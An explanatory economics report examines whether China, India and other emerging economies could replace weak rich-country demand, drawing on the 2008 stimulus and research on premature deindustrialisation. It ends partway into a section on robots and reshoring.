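Some countries have run deficits for decades without a crisis. A deficit that pays for factories and ports can lead to the exports that later repay it. Singapore ran current-account deficits of more than 10 per cent of GDP for much of the 1970s, while foreign companies built factories there that sold to the world. Among rich-country companies, such investment would help machinery makers more than those that sell to households. It also depends on somebody buying what the new factories make, which is less certain when rich-country consumers are cutting back. According to the IMF, recent net capital flows to emerging markets have gone more into bonds than into direct investment and shares.

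Blecker reports that if lenders let debt rise only in line with exports, foreign borrowing can raise a country's level of output but not its long-run growth rate. The country might import more for a few years, but after that its imports would again grow no faster than its exports allowed.

The United States can run a long deficit much more easily than the developing countries that would have to run one in this scenario, because it issues a reserve currency, one that other countries' central banks hold. Foreigners want dollars and American government bonds for their own purposes, so the US can borrow in the currency it prints. Dávila-Fernández and Sordi state Thirlwall's law specifically for countries that trade in a foreign currency, as nearly all developing countries do.

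Aid comes as grants or as loans on very easy terms, but there is little of it. The World Bank was the largest source of net new lending to the 78 most vulnerable countries in 2024, according to *Developing Countries’ Debt Outflows Hit 50-Year High During 2022–2024* (2025). The Bank provided the poorest countries with a record 18.3 billion dollars in new finance that year, including 7.5 billion in grants, Jordan News reported. Other governments received more in repayments from these countries than they lent them. Even if the World Bank lent and gave ten times as much, the money would cover less than a tenth of the gap.

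## Have emerging economies made up for weak rich-country demand before?

The closest test is the 2008 global financial crisis and the weak recovery in rich countries up to about 2015. American and European households cut back, while China and many other emerging economies kept growing. For about three years China replaced part of the lost demand, mainly by building railways, roads and housing, and to a small extent through consumer spending.

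### The collapse of 2009

After inflation, American households consumed a little over 1 per cent less in 2009 than in 2008, and euro-area households about 1 per cent less. Imports fell much further. The United States bought about 2.5 trillion dollars of foreign goods and services in 2008 and less than 2 trillion in 2009, partly because oil had become cheaper and people put off buying cars and appliances.

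Fardoust, Lin and Luo (2012), in *Demystifying China’s Fiscal Stimulus*, a World Bank paper, give the figures for the rest of the world.

| | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output, per cent change | 5.4 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| Output of emerging and developing economies, per cent change | 8.7 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Volume of world trade, per cent change | About 9 (average before the crisis) | 2.5 | Fell more than 10 |
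| China's output, per cent change | 14.2 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| China's current-account surplus, per cent of GDP | 10.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 |

Output in the advanced economies fell by 4 per cent in 2009, and growth elsewhere offset much but not all of the loss. The estimate that world output fell by 0.6 per cent overstates this offset because it uses PPP weights, which give emerging economies about half of world output. At market exchange rates they produced about a third, and the same growth rates imply that world output fell by about 1.7 per cent.

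The crisis reached developing countries through trade and finance. China's export volume fell by 10 per cent, which eliminated an estimated 20 to 36 million jobs there. Private lenders and investors sent about 270 billion dollars to emerging and developing economies in 2008 and 2009, down from 700 billion in 2007.

### Four trillion yuan

In November 2008, China's government announced a stimulus package of 4 trillion yuan (586 billion dollars), equal to 12.5 per cent of that year's GDP. The Australian Treasury's *China's stimulus package* (2011) breaks it down using figures from China's planning agency.

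| Purpose | Trillion yuan | Per cent of package |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, roads and other general infrastructure | 1.50 | 38 |
| Rebuilding after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake | 1.00 | 25 |
| Low-cost housing | 0.40 | 10 |
| Rural infrastructure | 0.37 | 9 |
| Industrial technology | 0.37 | 9 |
| Energy saving and lower emissions | 0.21 | 5 |
| Social security and health | 0.15 | 4 |

Only the last row was mainly meant to make households more secure, and nearly everything else was construction or equipment. Western governments, by contrast, mostly started by giving money to consumers. China also cut some taxes and subsidised some purchases. It halved the purchase tax on small cars, for example, and car sales rose by nearly half in 2009. But General Motors and Volkswagen built most of the cars they sold in China locally, so the boom helped their profits more than jobs in Michigan or Lower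 Saxony.

The headline figure for China's stimulus includes money for rebuilding Sichuan, which the government would have spent anyway. The IMF estimated that about 2 trillion yuan of the stimulus was new. This new money equalled 3.1 per cent of China's GDP in 2009 and a slightly smaller share, 2.7 per cent, the year after. The new spending in 2009 was worth about 150 billion dollars, while American imports fell by more than 500 billion.

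Bank lending added much more. The government raised its target for new loans from 4.7 trillion yuan in 2008 to 10 trillion in 2009, and banks lent 9.6 trillion. The law barred local governments from borrowing directly, so they set up companies known as local government financing vehicles, gave them land as collateral, and had them borrow from the banks.

By most estimates, the package raised Chinese growth considerably. One study that Fardoust and colleagues cite found that GDP would have been 2.6 per cent lower in 2009 without it and 0.6 per cent lower in 2010. Another estimated a medium-term gain of 1.1 yuan of output for each yuan spent, and 18 to 20 million more non-farm jobs in the first year. A third, reported in the Australian Treasury's *Effectiveness of the stimulus* (2011), put the total gain between 2009 and 2015 at 76 trillion yuan, or 19 yuan for each yuan of the package. That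 figure makes sense only if China would otherwise have had a slump lasting years.

### Who gained abroad

China's surplus fell from about 430 billion dollars in 2008 to about 260 billion in 2009. The American current-account deficit shrank by about 300 billion in the same year, so the fall in China's surplus equalled a little over half of that change. At first China's surplus shrank because its exports fell faster than its imports, but in 2010 its imports rose by nearly 40 per cent.

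Countries that sold raw materials for construction gained most. Iron ore roughly tripled in price between late 2008 and early 2011, and Australia, which supplies much of China's ore, avoided a recession. Fardoust and colleagues also cite an IMF estimate that the resilience of Brazil, Russia, India and China added between 0.3 and 1.1 percentage points to growth in low-income countries.

Among rich-country manufacturers, machinery makers did best. Germany's goods exports to China nearly doubled between 2008 and 2011. American exports to China rose by about half, or roughly 35 billion dollars, over the same period. That increase was about 0.3 per cent of what American households spent in a year. American unemployment stayed above 8 per cent until late 2012. Chinese demand kept some exporters in business, but it did little for people who had lost jobs in American shops, offices and building firms.

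### Had emerging economies decoupled?

Before the crisis, some economists argued that emerging economies had "decoupled", meaning that their booms and slumps no longer followed those of rich countries. Kose, Otrok and Prasad (2012), in *Global Business Cycles*, tested this with data from 1960 to 2008. They split the ups and downs of each country's output, consumption and investment into parts:

growth = a × world factor + b × group factor + c × country factor + remainder

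The world factor is whatever moves all countries together, and the group factor is whatever moves industrial countries together, or emerging markets together. The model estimates the factors from the data, along with a, b and c, which measure how strongly each country responds. The world factor's importance is the share of the variation in a country's growth that it explains.

Kose and colleagues found that industrial economies moved more closely with one another in 1985–2008 than before, and so did emerging markets, while the world factor, the movement common to all countries, became less important. This supports decoupling between the two groups. But the world factor also explains less when few large shocks hit every country at once, even if countries remain as exposed to such shocks as before. The period before 1985 included the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the data end just before the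 worst of the 2009 collapse.

Emerging and advanced economies slowed together between 2007 and 2009. Growth fell by about 6 percentage points in emerging and developing economies and by 6 to 7 points in advanced ones. As a group, emerging economies avoided recession mainly because they had been growing much faster beforehand. A country growing at 8 per cent can lose 6 points and still grow, but most emerging economies now grow at less than 8 per cent.

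### The case for rebalancing

In May 2009 Haruhiko Kuroda, then president of the Asian Development Bank (ADB), told its annual meeting that Asia had to rebalance its growth, as the Solomon Times (2009) reported. Many Asian economies produced more than they spent and relied on foreign customers to buy the rest. If Americans were going to borrow less and save more, Asian households and governments would have to spend more at home. The ADB's *The Global Economic Crisis* estimated that slower growth would leave 62.3 million more people in the region living on less than $1.25 a day in 2009 than if growth had continued at its 2007 rate.

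By September the bank had raised its 2009 growth forecast for developing Asia from 3.4 to 3.9 per cent, but it expected Cambodia's economy to shrink by 1.5 per cent (The Phnom Penh Post, *Predicted growth*, 2009). Cambodia sold clothes and holidays to foreigners and had a small home market, so it could not replace lost foreign sales with spending at home, as China did.

As China rebalanced, its trade surplus shrank, but investment mostly took the place of exports, and household consumption fell to about 35 per cent of GDP in 2010. Project Syndicate's *China's Construction Fetish* warned at the time of the stimulus that government investment could give the economy only a short-term boost, and that China would still depend on investment and exports afterwards.

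### When China built less

China's growth slowed from over 10 per cent in 2010 to about 7 per cent in 2015, as the government restrained credit and the country needed fewer new flats and steel mills. Between early 2011 and the end of 2015, the price of iron ore fell by more than three quarters and the price of copper by about half. The value of China's imports fell by about 14 per cent in 2015.

The countries that had gained from the building boom then suffered. Brazil's economy shrank by about 7 per cent over 2015 and 2016, partly because of political turmoil and its own budget problems. Growth across emerging and developing economies fell from more than 7 per cent in 2010 to a little over 4 per cent in 2015. Rich countries were still growing slowly then, so the support from China ended before they had fully recovered.

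### Why Chinese households consume so little

Chinese households consumed 56.1 trillion yuan in 2025, according to official figures in TrendForce's *China* (2026). That is 40 per cent of GDP, compared with about 57 per cent in India and 58 per cent worldwide. The share depends on how much of the country's income households receive and how much of that they save:

consumption share = income share × (1 − saving rate)

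Chinese households receive roughly 60 per cent of GDP as income after taxes and benefits and save about a third of it, so they consume about 40 per cent of GDP (0.6 × 0.67). If they saved only 15 per cent of their income, they would consume 51 per cent of GDP. If they saved the same share as now but received 70 per cent of GDP, they would consume 47 per cent.

Companies and the government keep the rest of the income, and policy favours companies. The IMF's yearly review of China's economy, *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), estimates that cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries cost about 4 per cent of GDP in 2023.

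Chinese households save so much partly to cover illness and old age, because their government spends less on health and social security than rich countries do. The household registration system, or *hukou*, ties many benefits to the place where a person is registered. About 200 million people have moved from the countryside to cities without gaining urban registration, and the IMF finds that they save more than similar registered city residents.

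China's property slump has made people more cautious. Housing investment fell from 12.3 per cent of GDP in 2020 to 6.1 per cent in 2025. Falling prices have made owners poorer, and many families paid for flats that developers have yet to finish. Chinese officials told the IMF that culture, the country's stage of development and the age of its population also explain high saving, and that saving will therefore fall only slowly.

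### Policy since 2025

China's government pledged in its outline for 2026–30 to raise household consumption's share of GDP "significantly", but also put manufacturing and technology ahead of consumption, according to The Jakarta Post's *China vows to raise household consumption significantly* (2025). Measures so far include payments to parents of young children, subsidised consumer loans and subsidies for people who trade in old cars and appliances. The IMF called the policies modest for the size of the problem, and expected the trade-in scheme mainly to bring purchases forward.

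China's retail sales of consumer goods rose by only 0.4 per cent in the year to October 2026. Yu (2026), in *China's Retail Sales Growth Slows to 0.4%, Missing Forecasts*, attributes this to a slump in car sales and to purchases people had already made. According to Xinhua's *China's retail sales of goods, services up 2.5 pct* (2026), sales of services grew by 4.9 per cent in the first ten months of the year, while sales of goods grew by 0.9 per cent. Spending on services such as tourism and sport is good for Chinese employment, but most services can't be traded internationally, so it brings fewer orders to foreign firms than spending on goods.

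In July 2026 China's government published its first five-year plan devoted to consumption. The plan projects retail sales of 60 trillion yuan in 2030, up from 50.1 trillion in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Fixing China's Consumption Bottleneck* (2026). That is growth of 3.7 per cent a year. The IMF forecasts that GDP in yuan will grow by about 5 per cent a year, so retail sales would fall from 36 to 33 per cent of GDP even if the government met its projection. Total household consumption could still rise as a share of GDP, because retail sales leave out many services. But the IMF forecasts that consumption, including the government's, will grow no faster than GDP between 2026 and 2030.

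Stronger reforms could do more. The IMF review estimates that doubling rural social spending would raise consumption by 1.8 per cent of GDP, at a yearly cost of 1 per cent of GDP, and that giving urban status to 100 million migrants would add another 1.0 per cent of GDP. *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth* (Garcia-Macia, 2026) estimates that all the IMF's recommended reforms together would raise consumption by about 4 percentage points of GDP over five years.

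Four per cent of today's GDP is about 830 billion dollars a year. If 10 cents of each extra dollar reached rich-country firms, as assumed earlier for emerging markets as a whole, those firms would gain 83 billion dollars a year, or about 4 per cent of the central estimate of the demand gap.

### A trillion-dollar surplus

China currently adds less to world demand than to world output. The IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026) reported that "strong exports offset weak domestic demand" in late 2025, and that China's goods trade surplus reached a record 1.2 trillion dollars that year. Net exports contributed 1.6 percentage points of the year's 5 per cent growth. The Straits Times' *China's trade surplus soars past $1 trillion as AI boom powers exports* (2026) reported that the surplus passed 1 trillion dollars again in the first ten months of 2026, helped by the worldwide race to build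 AI infrastructure.

China's current-account surplus is smaller, at 3.3 per cent of GDP in 2025, partly because Chinese tourists and firms spend more on foreign services than foreigners spend on Chinese ones. It still grew by about 300 billion dollars in 2025, the largest increase for any country in 25 years. The IMF's *External Sector Report* (Allen, Caruso Bloeck and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the rise since 2023 to falling investment, first in housing and then in factories and infrastructure. China no longer builds on the scale that supported world demand in 2009, and household spending has not made up the difference.

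If China spent its whole surplus on foreign goods and services, other countries would sell it nearly 700 billion dollars more a year, about a third of the demand gap. The IMF expects the surplus to shrink only to 2.2 per cent of GDP by 2030.

Goldberg and Ruta conclude that China is not replacing Western markets for developing countries' exports, because it runs large surpluses and its share of world imports is declining. They also cite evidence that Chinese subsidies have raised China's exports to developing countries more than its exports to advanced ones, so factories in developing countries face more competition.

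### China as a customer

China is nevertheless one of the two largest importers of goods. It imported 18.82 trillion yuan of goods in the first ten months of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). That is about 2.8 trillion dollars, not far below what the United States buys. Imports grew by 23.6 per cent from a year earlier, while exports grew by 17.6 per cent. Xinhua's *China's foreign trade growth picks up pace on stellar imports* (2026) reports record purchases from Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. This growth came after Goldberg and Ruta wrote, and if it lasts, China's share of world imports may stop falling.

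Although imports grew faster than exports, China's trade surplus for the ten months rose from about 6.9 trillion yuan in 2025 to 7.2 trillion in 2026, according to customs figures, because exports started from a higher level. Consumer spending doesn't explain the jump in imports, since Chinese shoppers bought barely more goods than a year earlier. Higher oil and chip prices must account for some of it. China also imports parts for the electronics it exports, and its exports of integrated circuits roughly doubled in value.

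Poor countries now have easier access to the Chinese market. Since December 2024 China has charged no tariffs on goods from the least developed countries with which it has diplomatic relations, and in 2025 it promised the same to almost every country in Africa. This helps a Kenyan avocado grower or a Tanzanian coffee exporter. It makes little difference to Zambia or Angola, whose copper and oil already faced little or no tariff. Africa as a whole still buys much more from China than it sells there.

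### India as a customer

India looks more like the buyer that optimists have in mind, because its households consume 57 per cent of GDP and it already imports more than it exports. But at market exchange rates, Indian households spend about a third as much in total as Chinese households. India imports about 1 trillion dollars of goods and services a year, much of it crude oil, gold and electronic parts. If India raised all its imports by a tenth, foreign sellers would gain about 100 billion dollars, a twentieth of the demand gap.

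India also faced the external constraint after 2008, when it could add to world demand only as long as foreigners were willing to finance its current-account deficit. The government cut taxes and borrowed to support spending, and the economy recovered quickly, but the deficit then widened to almost 5 per cent of GDP in the 2012–13 financial year. When investors began to expect higher American interest rates in the summer of 2013, the rupee lost about a fifth of its value in four months, and the government raised taxes on gold imports to save foreign currency.

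### How an AI shock would differ

China's 2008 stimulus package ran for 27 months, which was long enough to be useful because American consumption was back at its pre-crisis level within about three years. AI displacement could lower labour income for decades, or permanently. If China spent 3 per cent of GDP on new stimulus every year, as it did in 2009, that would now be about 630 billion dollars a year. Even if every dollar went abroad, this would cover less than a third of the demand gap. Borrowing the money would add about 3 per cent of GDP to government debt each year. Official government debt rose from 17 per cent of GDP in 2008 to 68 per cent in 2025, and the IMF already expects it to reach 87 per cent by 2030.

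China also had more worth building in 2008 than it does now. It had few fast railways and a shortage of modern housing, so it could spend trillions of yuan on them and get good use from much of what it built. The IMF now finds that returns on new capital in China are low and that some industries have too many factories, so a second stimulus would have to go mainly to households.

The 2008 crisis began in American and European banks and then spread to China and India, whereas AI can replace workers in Shanghai and Bengaluru as directly as in London. Unemployment among young Chinese was already 16.5 per cent in December 2025, and Chinese households have saved more as they became less confident about their jobs and incomes. If AI made office jobs in China less secure, households would probably save still more, just when exporters in rich countries hoped they would spend. In 2009 the Chinese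 government could move migrant workers from export factories to building sites, but construction jobs would be a poor fit for accountants who lost their work to AI.

An AI shock might be gentler than the 2008 crisis in one respect. Output fell in 2008 as banks stopped lending, whereas AI would raise output and leave its owners with money to invest. Their orders for chips and other equipment already support incomes in China and its neighbours, but these are sales to rich countries, so they would shrink if the data-centre boom ended.

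## Was industrialisation already getting harder before AI?

China became a large market partly by moving hundreds of millions of people from farms into factories, building sites and city services. If other poor countries could do the same, exporters in rich countries could expect many more customers in twenty or thirty years. But this had become harder in most of Latin America and Africa long before generative AI appeared, because manufacturing's share of jobs peaked early, a pattern called premature deindustrialisation. Economists disagree about why the peak came early, and factory jobs have recently been growing again in some of the poorest countries.

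### Why factories mattered

A farm worker who left school at twelve can learn to run a sewing machine in a few weeks, but has little chance of a job in a bank. Banks and mines produce a lot per worker but hire few people without qualifications. Manufacturing was unusual because it was productive and also hired many unskilled people (Rodrik, 2016, *Premature deindustrialization*). Factories could also keep growing by exporting. *Industrial Development*, a survey of the research by Amodio, Poschke and colleagues (2026), describes a simulation of South Korea's growth between 1971 and 2005 in which, without trade, the same productivity gains did not produce the rise in factory jobs that the country had.

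Poor countries' factories also seemed to catch up with rich ones almost automatically. Rodrik found in 2013 that the gap in manufacturing output per worker closed by 2 to 3 per cent a year, whatever the quality of a country's schools or government. At 2.5 per cent, half the gap disappears in about 28 years. Whole economies did not catch up in this way, so a poor country could apparently grow faster just by moving people into factories.

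This finding now looks less general. Rodrik's data mostly covered larger, registered firms. Amodio and colleagues report that when other economists included self-employed people and informal workshops, they found no automatic catching up between 1990 and 2018. A worker who leaves a farm for a registered shoe factory may therefore raise a country's productivity much more than one who leaves for an informal shoe workshop.

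Manufacturing was the usual route to fast growth, though a few countries found others. Thirteen economies have grown by at least 7 per cent a year for 25 years or more since 1950. Most were East Asian exporters of manufactured goods, but the group also includes Botswana and Oman, which sold commodities, and Malta, which sold services.

### Why factory jobs rise and then fall

Manufacturing's share of jobs normally rises and then falls as a country gets richer. At first, farms need fewer workers and families spend their extra income on clothes, pots and radios, so factories hire. Later, families spend more of each extra dollar on services such as health care and restaurant meals. Productivity also usually grows faster in factories than in services, which reduces the number of factory workers needed.

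Suppose output per worker doubles in factories and stays the same in services. Goods become much cheaper relative to services, and people buy 40 per cent more goods. Factories then need only 1.4/2 = 70 per cent of their former workers, so jobs fall by 30 per cent even though output has risen. Factory jobs would grow only if people bought more than twice as many goods as before.

Rodrik tracks both manufacturing output and manufacturing jobs, because they can move in opposite directions. In the United States, manufacturing's share of employment fell from around a quarter in the 1950s to less than a tenth, while its share of GDP at constant prices hardly changed. In many developing countries, both shares have fallen.

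### Lower peaks at lower incomes

Rodrik used a University of Groningen database that covers 42 rich and poor countries from around 1950 to the early 2010s. For each country he estimated a curve of the form

manufacturing's share = country effect + population effect + a ln y − b (ln y)²

where y is income per person. The country effect removes fixed features such as geography. The curve peaks where ln y = a/2b, and Rodrik let a and b differ before and after 1990 to see whether the peak had moved.

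| | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak share of jobs, per cent | 21.5 | 18.9 |
| Income per person at the peak in jobs, dollars | 11,048 | 4,273 |
| Peak share of output at constant prices, per cent | 27.9 | 24.1 |
| Income per person at the peak in output, dollars | 47,099 | 20,537 |

Manufacturing's peak share of jobs was less than 3 percentage points lower after 1990 than before, but the income per person at which it occurred fell by 61 per cent, from 11,048 dollars to 4,273 (in 1990 dollars at purchasing power parity). A country whose income per person grows by 4 per cent a year takes 24 years to get from the lower figure to the higher, so manufacturing's share of jobs now starts to fall about a generation sooner. The evidence of a similar change in output is weaker, because the margins of error before and after 1990 overlap widely.

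According to a World Economic Forum article (2015), the turning point fell from 34,000 dollars in 1970 to about 9,000 in 2010. These figures differ a good deal from Rodrik's, but the fall is even steeper.

Manufacturing's share of jobs peaked at a lower level in Brazil than in Britain, and at a lower income per person. Rodrik dates Britain's peak to 1961, and about a third of British workers still had manufacturing jobs in the 1970s. Brazil's share peaked in 1986 at roughly 16 per cent. Rodrik's column, reprinted in BRICS Magazine as *Postindustrial False Start*, puts income per person at 9,000 to 11,000 dollars when the share began to fall in Britain and other early industrialisers, and at 5,000 dollars when it began to fall in Brazil. The 2016 article gives about 14,000 dollars for Britain, so these incomes are rough.

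The pattern is similar for industry as a whole, which includes construction, mining and utilities as well as manufacturing. Amodio and colleagues find that industry's share of jobs peaked at 40 to 50 per cent in the United States and western Europe, about 35 per cent in Japan, about 30 per cent in Mexico and India, and less than 25 per cent in Bangladesh and Thailand. China's peak of about 35 per cent, in 2014, was high for a country that industrialised late. In such countries, industry often reaches much the same share of output as it did in those that industrialised early, but a smaller share of jobs.

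### Asia's exception

Rodrik also asked how far manufacturing had shrunk beyond what a country's income and population would predict. The working-paper version, also called *Premature Deindustrialization* (Rodrik, 2015), gives the results by region. The figures below compare the years after 2000 with the 1950s, or with the 1960s for Africa.

| Unexplained change, percentage points | Share of jobs | Share of output at constant prices |
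|---|---|---|
| Latin America | −13.1 | −10.1 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa without Mauritius | −3.5 | −4.2 |
| Advanced economies | −9.6 | +2.1 |
| Asia | +0.4 | +4.4 |

Asia's gain in jobs and the advanced economies' gain in output are too small to distinguish from zero. The Asian group consists of eleven economies, including Japan, and most of them were successful exporters. The African losses disappear when Mauritius, also a strong exporter, is included.

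When Rodrik divided countries by what they exported, manufacturing output held up in those that mainly exported manufactured goods and fell by about 12 points in the rest. But manufacturing's share of jobs still fell by about 9 points in the first group, compared with 12 points in the second.

Low-skilled workers bore nearly all the losses in a separate set of 40 mostly rich countries. Manufacturing's share of low-skilled jobs in those countries fell by 4 percentage points between 1995 and 2009, while its share of high-skilled jobs rose slightly. If the same happens in poor countries, factories will offer fewer jobs to the people who most need them.

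### Importing the fall in prices

Rising productivity at home can explain why rich countries lost factory jobs while keeping their output, but not why Latin America and Africa lost both. Rodrik suggests that these countries imported deindustrialisation through prices. Productivity gains elsewhere made manufactured goods cheaper worldwide, and countries that opened to trade had to accept the lower prices.

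In Rodrik's model of a country too small to influence world prices, manufacturing's share of jobs changes in proportion to

p + m − n

Here p is the yearly change in the price of manufactured goods relative to everything else, m is productivity growth in manufacturing and n is productivity growth in the rest of the economy. Suppose m is 3 per cent and n is 1 per cent. If goods get 1 per cent cheaper each year, p + m − n is +1 and factories gain workers. If goods get 4 per cent cheaper, it is −2 and factories lose workers, even though their productivity is growing faster than the rest of the economy's. On this account, Asian exporters avoided such losses because their factories' productivity rose faster than prices fell.

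Rodrik considers this account plausible but doesn't test it fully. It doesn't fit well with the timing in Latin America. Most of the region opened to trade in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but the unexplained loss of factory jobs had already reached 5 points in the 1970s and 7.9 in the 1980s, about 60 per cent of the eventual total. Rodrik also notes that relative prices seem to have moved less against manufacturing in Latin America than elsewhere, although its losses were the largest. The debt crisis of the 1980s may account for part of the early loss.

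### Farms, technology or trade

Federico Huneeus and Richard Rogerson attribute early peaks in factories' share of jobs to slow growth in farm productivity in countries that started industrialising late. In their model, which Amodio and colleagues summarise, factories gain workers from farms and lose them to services. Suppose a country has 100 workers, most of them farmers. Six in ten of those who leave farms go to factories, and rising productivity moves 3 workers from factories to services each decade. If better seeds and tractors free 10 farm workers a decade, factories gain 6, lose 3 and grow. If farms free only 4, factories gain 2.4 and lose 3, so they start to shrink while most people still farm.

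Fujiwara and Matsuyama (2024), in *A Technology-Gap Model of 'Premature' Deindustrialization*, model how delays in adopting technology affect industrialisation. If the world's best farms improve by 3 per cent a year and a poor country is 20 years behind them, its farms produce about 45 per cent less per worker. In services, where the best firms improve by 1 per cent a year, a 40-year delay leaves it about 33 per cent behind. In manufacturing, a 10-year delay at 2 per cent a year leaves it 18 per cent behind. Because the gap is smallest in manufacturing, the country needs relatively few people to make its goods and relatively many to grow its food. Manufacturing's share of jobs therefore peaks later than in countries that adopt technology sooner, at a lower level and a lower income.

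Both explanations work without foreign trade. Sposi, Yi and Zhang (2025), in *Premature Deindustrialization and Industry Polarization*, add trade to a model in which productivity grows at different rates in different sectors. Trade alone does not cause premature deindustrialisation in their model, but it makes it worse by spreading the fall in the relative price of manufactured goods across countries. Trade also produces what they call industry polarisation, in which a few countries manufacture goods for the rest and manufacturing's share of the economy varies more and more between countries.

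Economists can use different facts to tell these explanations apart. If slow progress in farming is the cause, countries where farming improved quickly should have had higher manufacturing peaks. East Asia fits this, but it also exported a great deal, so its record alone can't show whether farming or trade was responsible. Fujiwara and Matsuyama's explanation requires the productivity gap between rich and poor countries to be largest in farming and, to match Rodrik's numbers, smallest in manufacturing. That is hard to reconcile with recent estimates, reported by Amodio and colleagues, that show gaps only in internationally traded sectors, including manufacturing.

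In the model of Sposi and colleagues, neither farm productivity nor adoption delays make countries specialise, so polarisation suggests that trade plays a role. But another study in the survey attributes only about a third of the average change in manufacturing's share to trade specialisation and trade imbalances together. The evidence so far suggests that industrialisation became harder mainly because of differences in productivity growth, and that trade added to the difficulty. A poor country that closed itself to trade would therefore recover only part of the manufacturing it had lost, and its factories could sell only to a small home market.

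### Competition from China

China, the largest manufacturing country, increased its share of world manufacturing output from 2 per cent in 1990 to 18 per cent in 2013, measured in constant prices, according to Rodrik's figures. A Kenyan or Peruvian firm that wanted to sell shoes in Europe, or even at home, had to match Chinese prices.

Amodio and colleagues found some direct evidence that China's rise slowed learning in some African countries by pushing them towards simpler products, from which firms learn less. Between 2001 and 2014, Chinese and other East Asian demand for oil and metals made many African economies grow fast, but their factories did not grow with them.

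China's subsidies increase competition, especially in electrical machinery and cars, the kinds of product a country might move on to after clothing. Goldberg and Ruta report that the subsidies also reduce other countries' exports, because subsidised Chinese products replace goods China used to import. In shipbuilding, Chinese subsidies took business from more efficient yards in Japan and South Korea.

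China can't have started the decline, though, because it made only about 1 per cent of the world's manufactured goods in 1980, when Latin America was already losing ground. Latin America's share of world manufacturing output was 6 per cent in both 1990 and 2013, while western Europe's fell from 19 to 13 per cent, so China did not simply take Latin America's place. China probably affected poor countries mainly by keeping new factories from opening, which is harder to measure than closures.

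Rising Chinese wages should make it somewhat easier for other developing countries to compete in manufacturing, as they already have in clothing. But firms in poor countries learned much of what they know from foreign investors, and Goldberg and Ruta report that foreign direct investment in emerging markets fell from 731 billion dollars in 2019 to 435 billion in 2023.

### A manufacturing revival?

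Rodrik's data ended just as the trend was changing in some countries. In *A manufacturing renaissance?*, Kruse, Mensah and colleagues (2021) built a new database of 51 economies from 1990 to 2018, with much better coverage of low-income countries. Between 2010 and 2018, manufacturing's share of jobs rose from 11.9 to 13.4 per cent in developing Asia and by 1.2 points to 8.4 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. After allowing for income and population, sub-Saharan Africa had regained more than half of the share it lost between 1960 and 2010.

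The African revival disappeared when Kruse and colleagues limited their sample to the countries that Rodrik had studied. Their broader sample probably gives a better picture of the continent, but it includes more countries with poor statistics.

Ethiopia shows how poor the statistics can be. The national labour force surveys imply that manufacturing jobs grew by 2.7 per cent a year between 2005 and 2013, more slowly than total employment, so manufacturing's share of employment fell. Surveys of small workshops imply growth of 14.6 per cent a year over nearly the same period, and the census of larger factories gives 15.3 per cent a year for 2010 to 2015. Kruse and colleagues combined several of these sources, and choosing different ones could have turned a rise in manufacturing's share into a fall.

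The peaks also come later in newer data. Rodrik dated the peak in manufacturing jobs to 1978 in Ghana, 2001 in Indonesia and 2002 in India. For industry as a whole, Amodio and colleagues date it to 2017 in Ghana, 2015 in Indonesia and 2016 in India. Building booms explain some of the difference, since industry includes construction. But six of the peaks in Amodio and colleagues' chart, including Vietnam's, fall in 2018, the last year of the data, so those countries may not have peaked by then.

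The revival weakens the claim that poor countries have already passed their peak in factory jobs, but it is much weaker evidence that they can still grow rich through manufacturing as earlier industrialisers did. Sub-Saharan Africa has 8.4 per cent of its workers in manufacturing, less than half the 18.9 per cent peak that Rodrik estimates for the period after 1990. France, Germany, Sweden and Britain once had a quarter to a third. At the pace of 2010 to 2018, sub-Saharan Africa would need 70 years to reach Rodrik's peak, and developing Asia would need about 29.

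Kruse and colleagues find that small, unregistered firms created many of the new African jobs, and that the growth was linked to demand at home rather than exports. A carpenter in Accra who hires two helpers to make beds for the neighbourhood adds to manufacturing employment but earns no dollars to pay for imports. Whether such firms raise living standards depends on their methods. Some use modern equipment and could grow, while others still use traditional methods. The later journal version, *A manufacturing (re)naissance?*, distinguishes a renaissance in several middle-income countries from a first industrialisation in low-income ones, and still finds unregistered firms behind the African growth.

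### A larger middle class on less secure pay

Early deindustrialisation has not stopped the consumer class from growing. It was under way in Latin America and Africa for decades while the number of consumers rose worldwide, and India has grown quickly while many of its people moved straight from farms into services. World Data Lab expects most of the new consumers in 2026 to be in India and China, where Amodio and colleagues estimate that industry's share of jobs has already peaked. Forecasts of middle-class growth therefore don't depend on a new wave of factories there. They are more doubtful for Africa, where far fewer people have reached the consumer-class threshold.

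The kind of work people find affects what they buy. When the United States cut tariffs on Vietnamese goods in 2001, exporters grew and workers moved from tiny household businesses into more productive registered firms. A registered worker with a monthly wage can borrow to buy a motorbike or a refrigerator, while a street trader with the same average income has to keep more cash for bad weeks. Rodrik describes the opposite in Latin America, where informal work spread as manufacturing shrank, and in Africa, where people who moved to cities crowded into petty trade. The growth African countries did have came largely from commodity booms, transfers and foreign capital, all of which can fall quickly.

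Factory jobs have also drawn students out of school. In Mexico, between 1986 and 2000, about one student left for every 25 jobs that new export factories created. Those students earned money sooner but were less prepared for the office and technical jobs that pay middle-class wages.

Factories also brought workers together in trade unions and political parties, which in western Europe won pensions, sick pay and unemployment benefits. Rodrik hypothesises that workers in countries without a large industrial workforce will find it harder to win such benefits, because market traders and drivers are difficult to organise. If he is right, more of the new middle class will have to rely on their own savings when they fall ill or lose work, and so will spend less of what they earn.

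## Will AI and robots move factory work back to rich countries?

Some poorer countries have lost factory jobs to robots in rich countries, but the measured losses are small, and some economists find that firms with robots buy more from abroad. Many countries begin to industrialise by making clothes, and in late 2026 robots could still do only the simpler sewing steps. American tariffs are a more immediate threat to poor countries' factories. Robots may also cut jobs in those factories even if production stays where it is.

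### What keeps a shirt factory abroad

A company that sells shirts in the United States has reason to go on making them abroad as long as

wh + s + tv + d < m + w′h′

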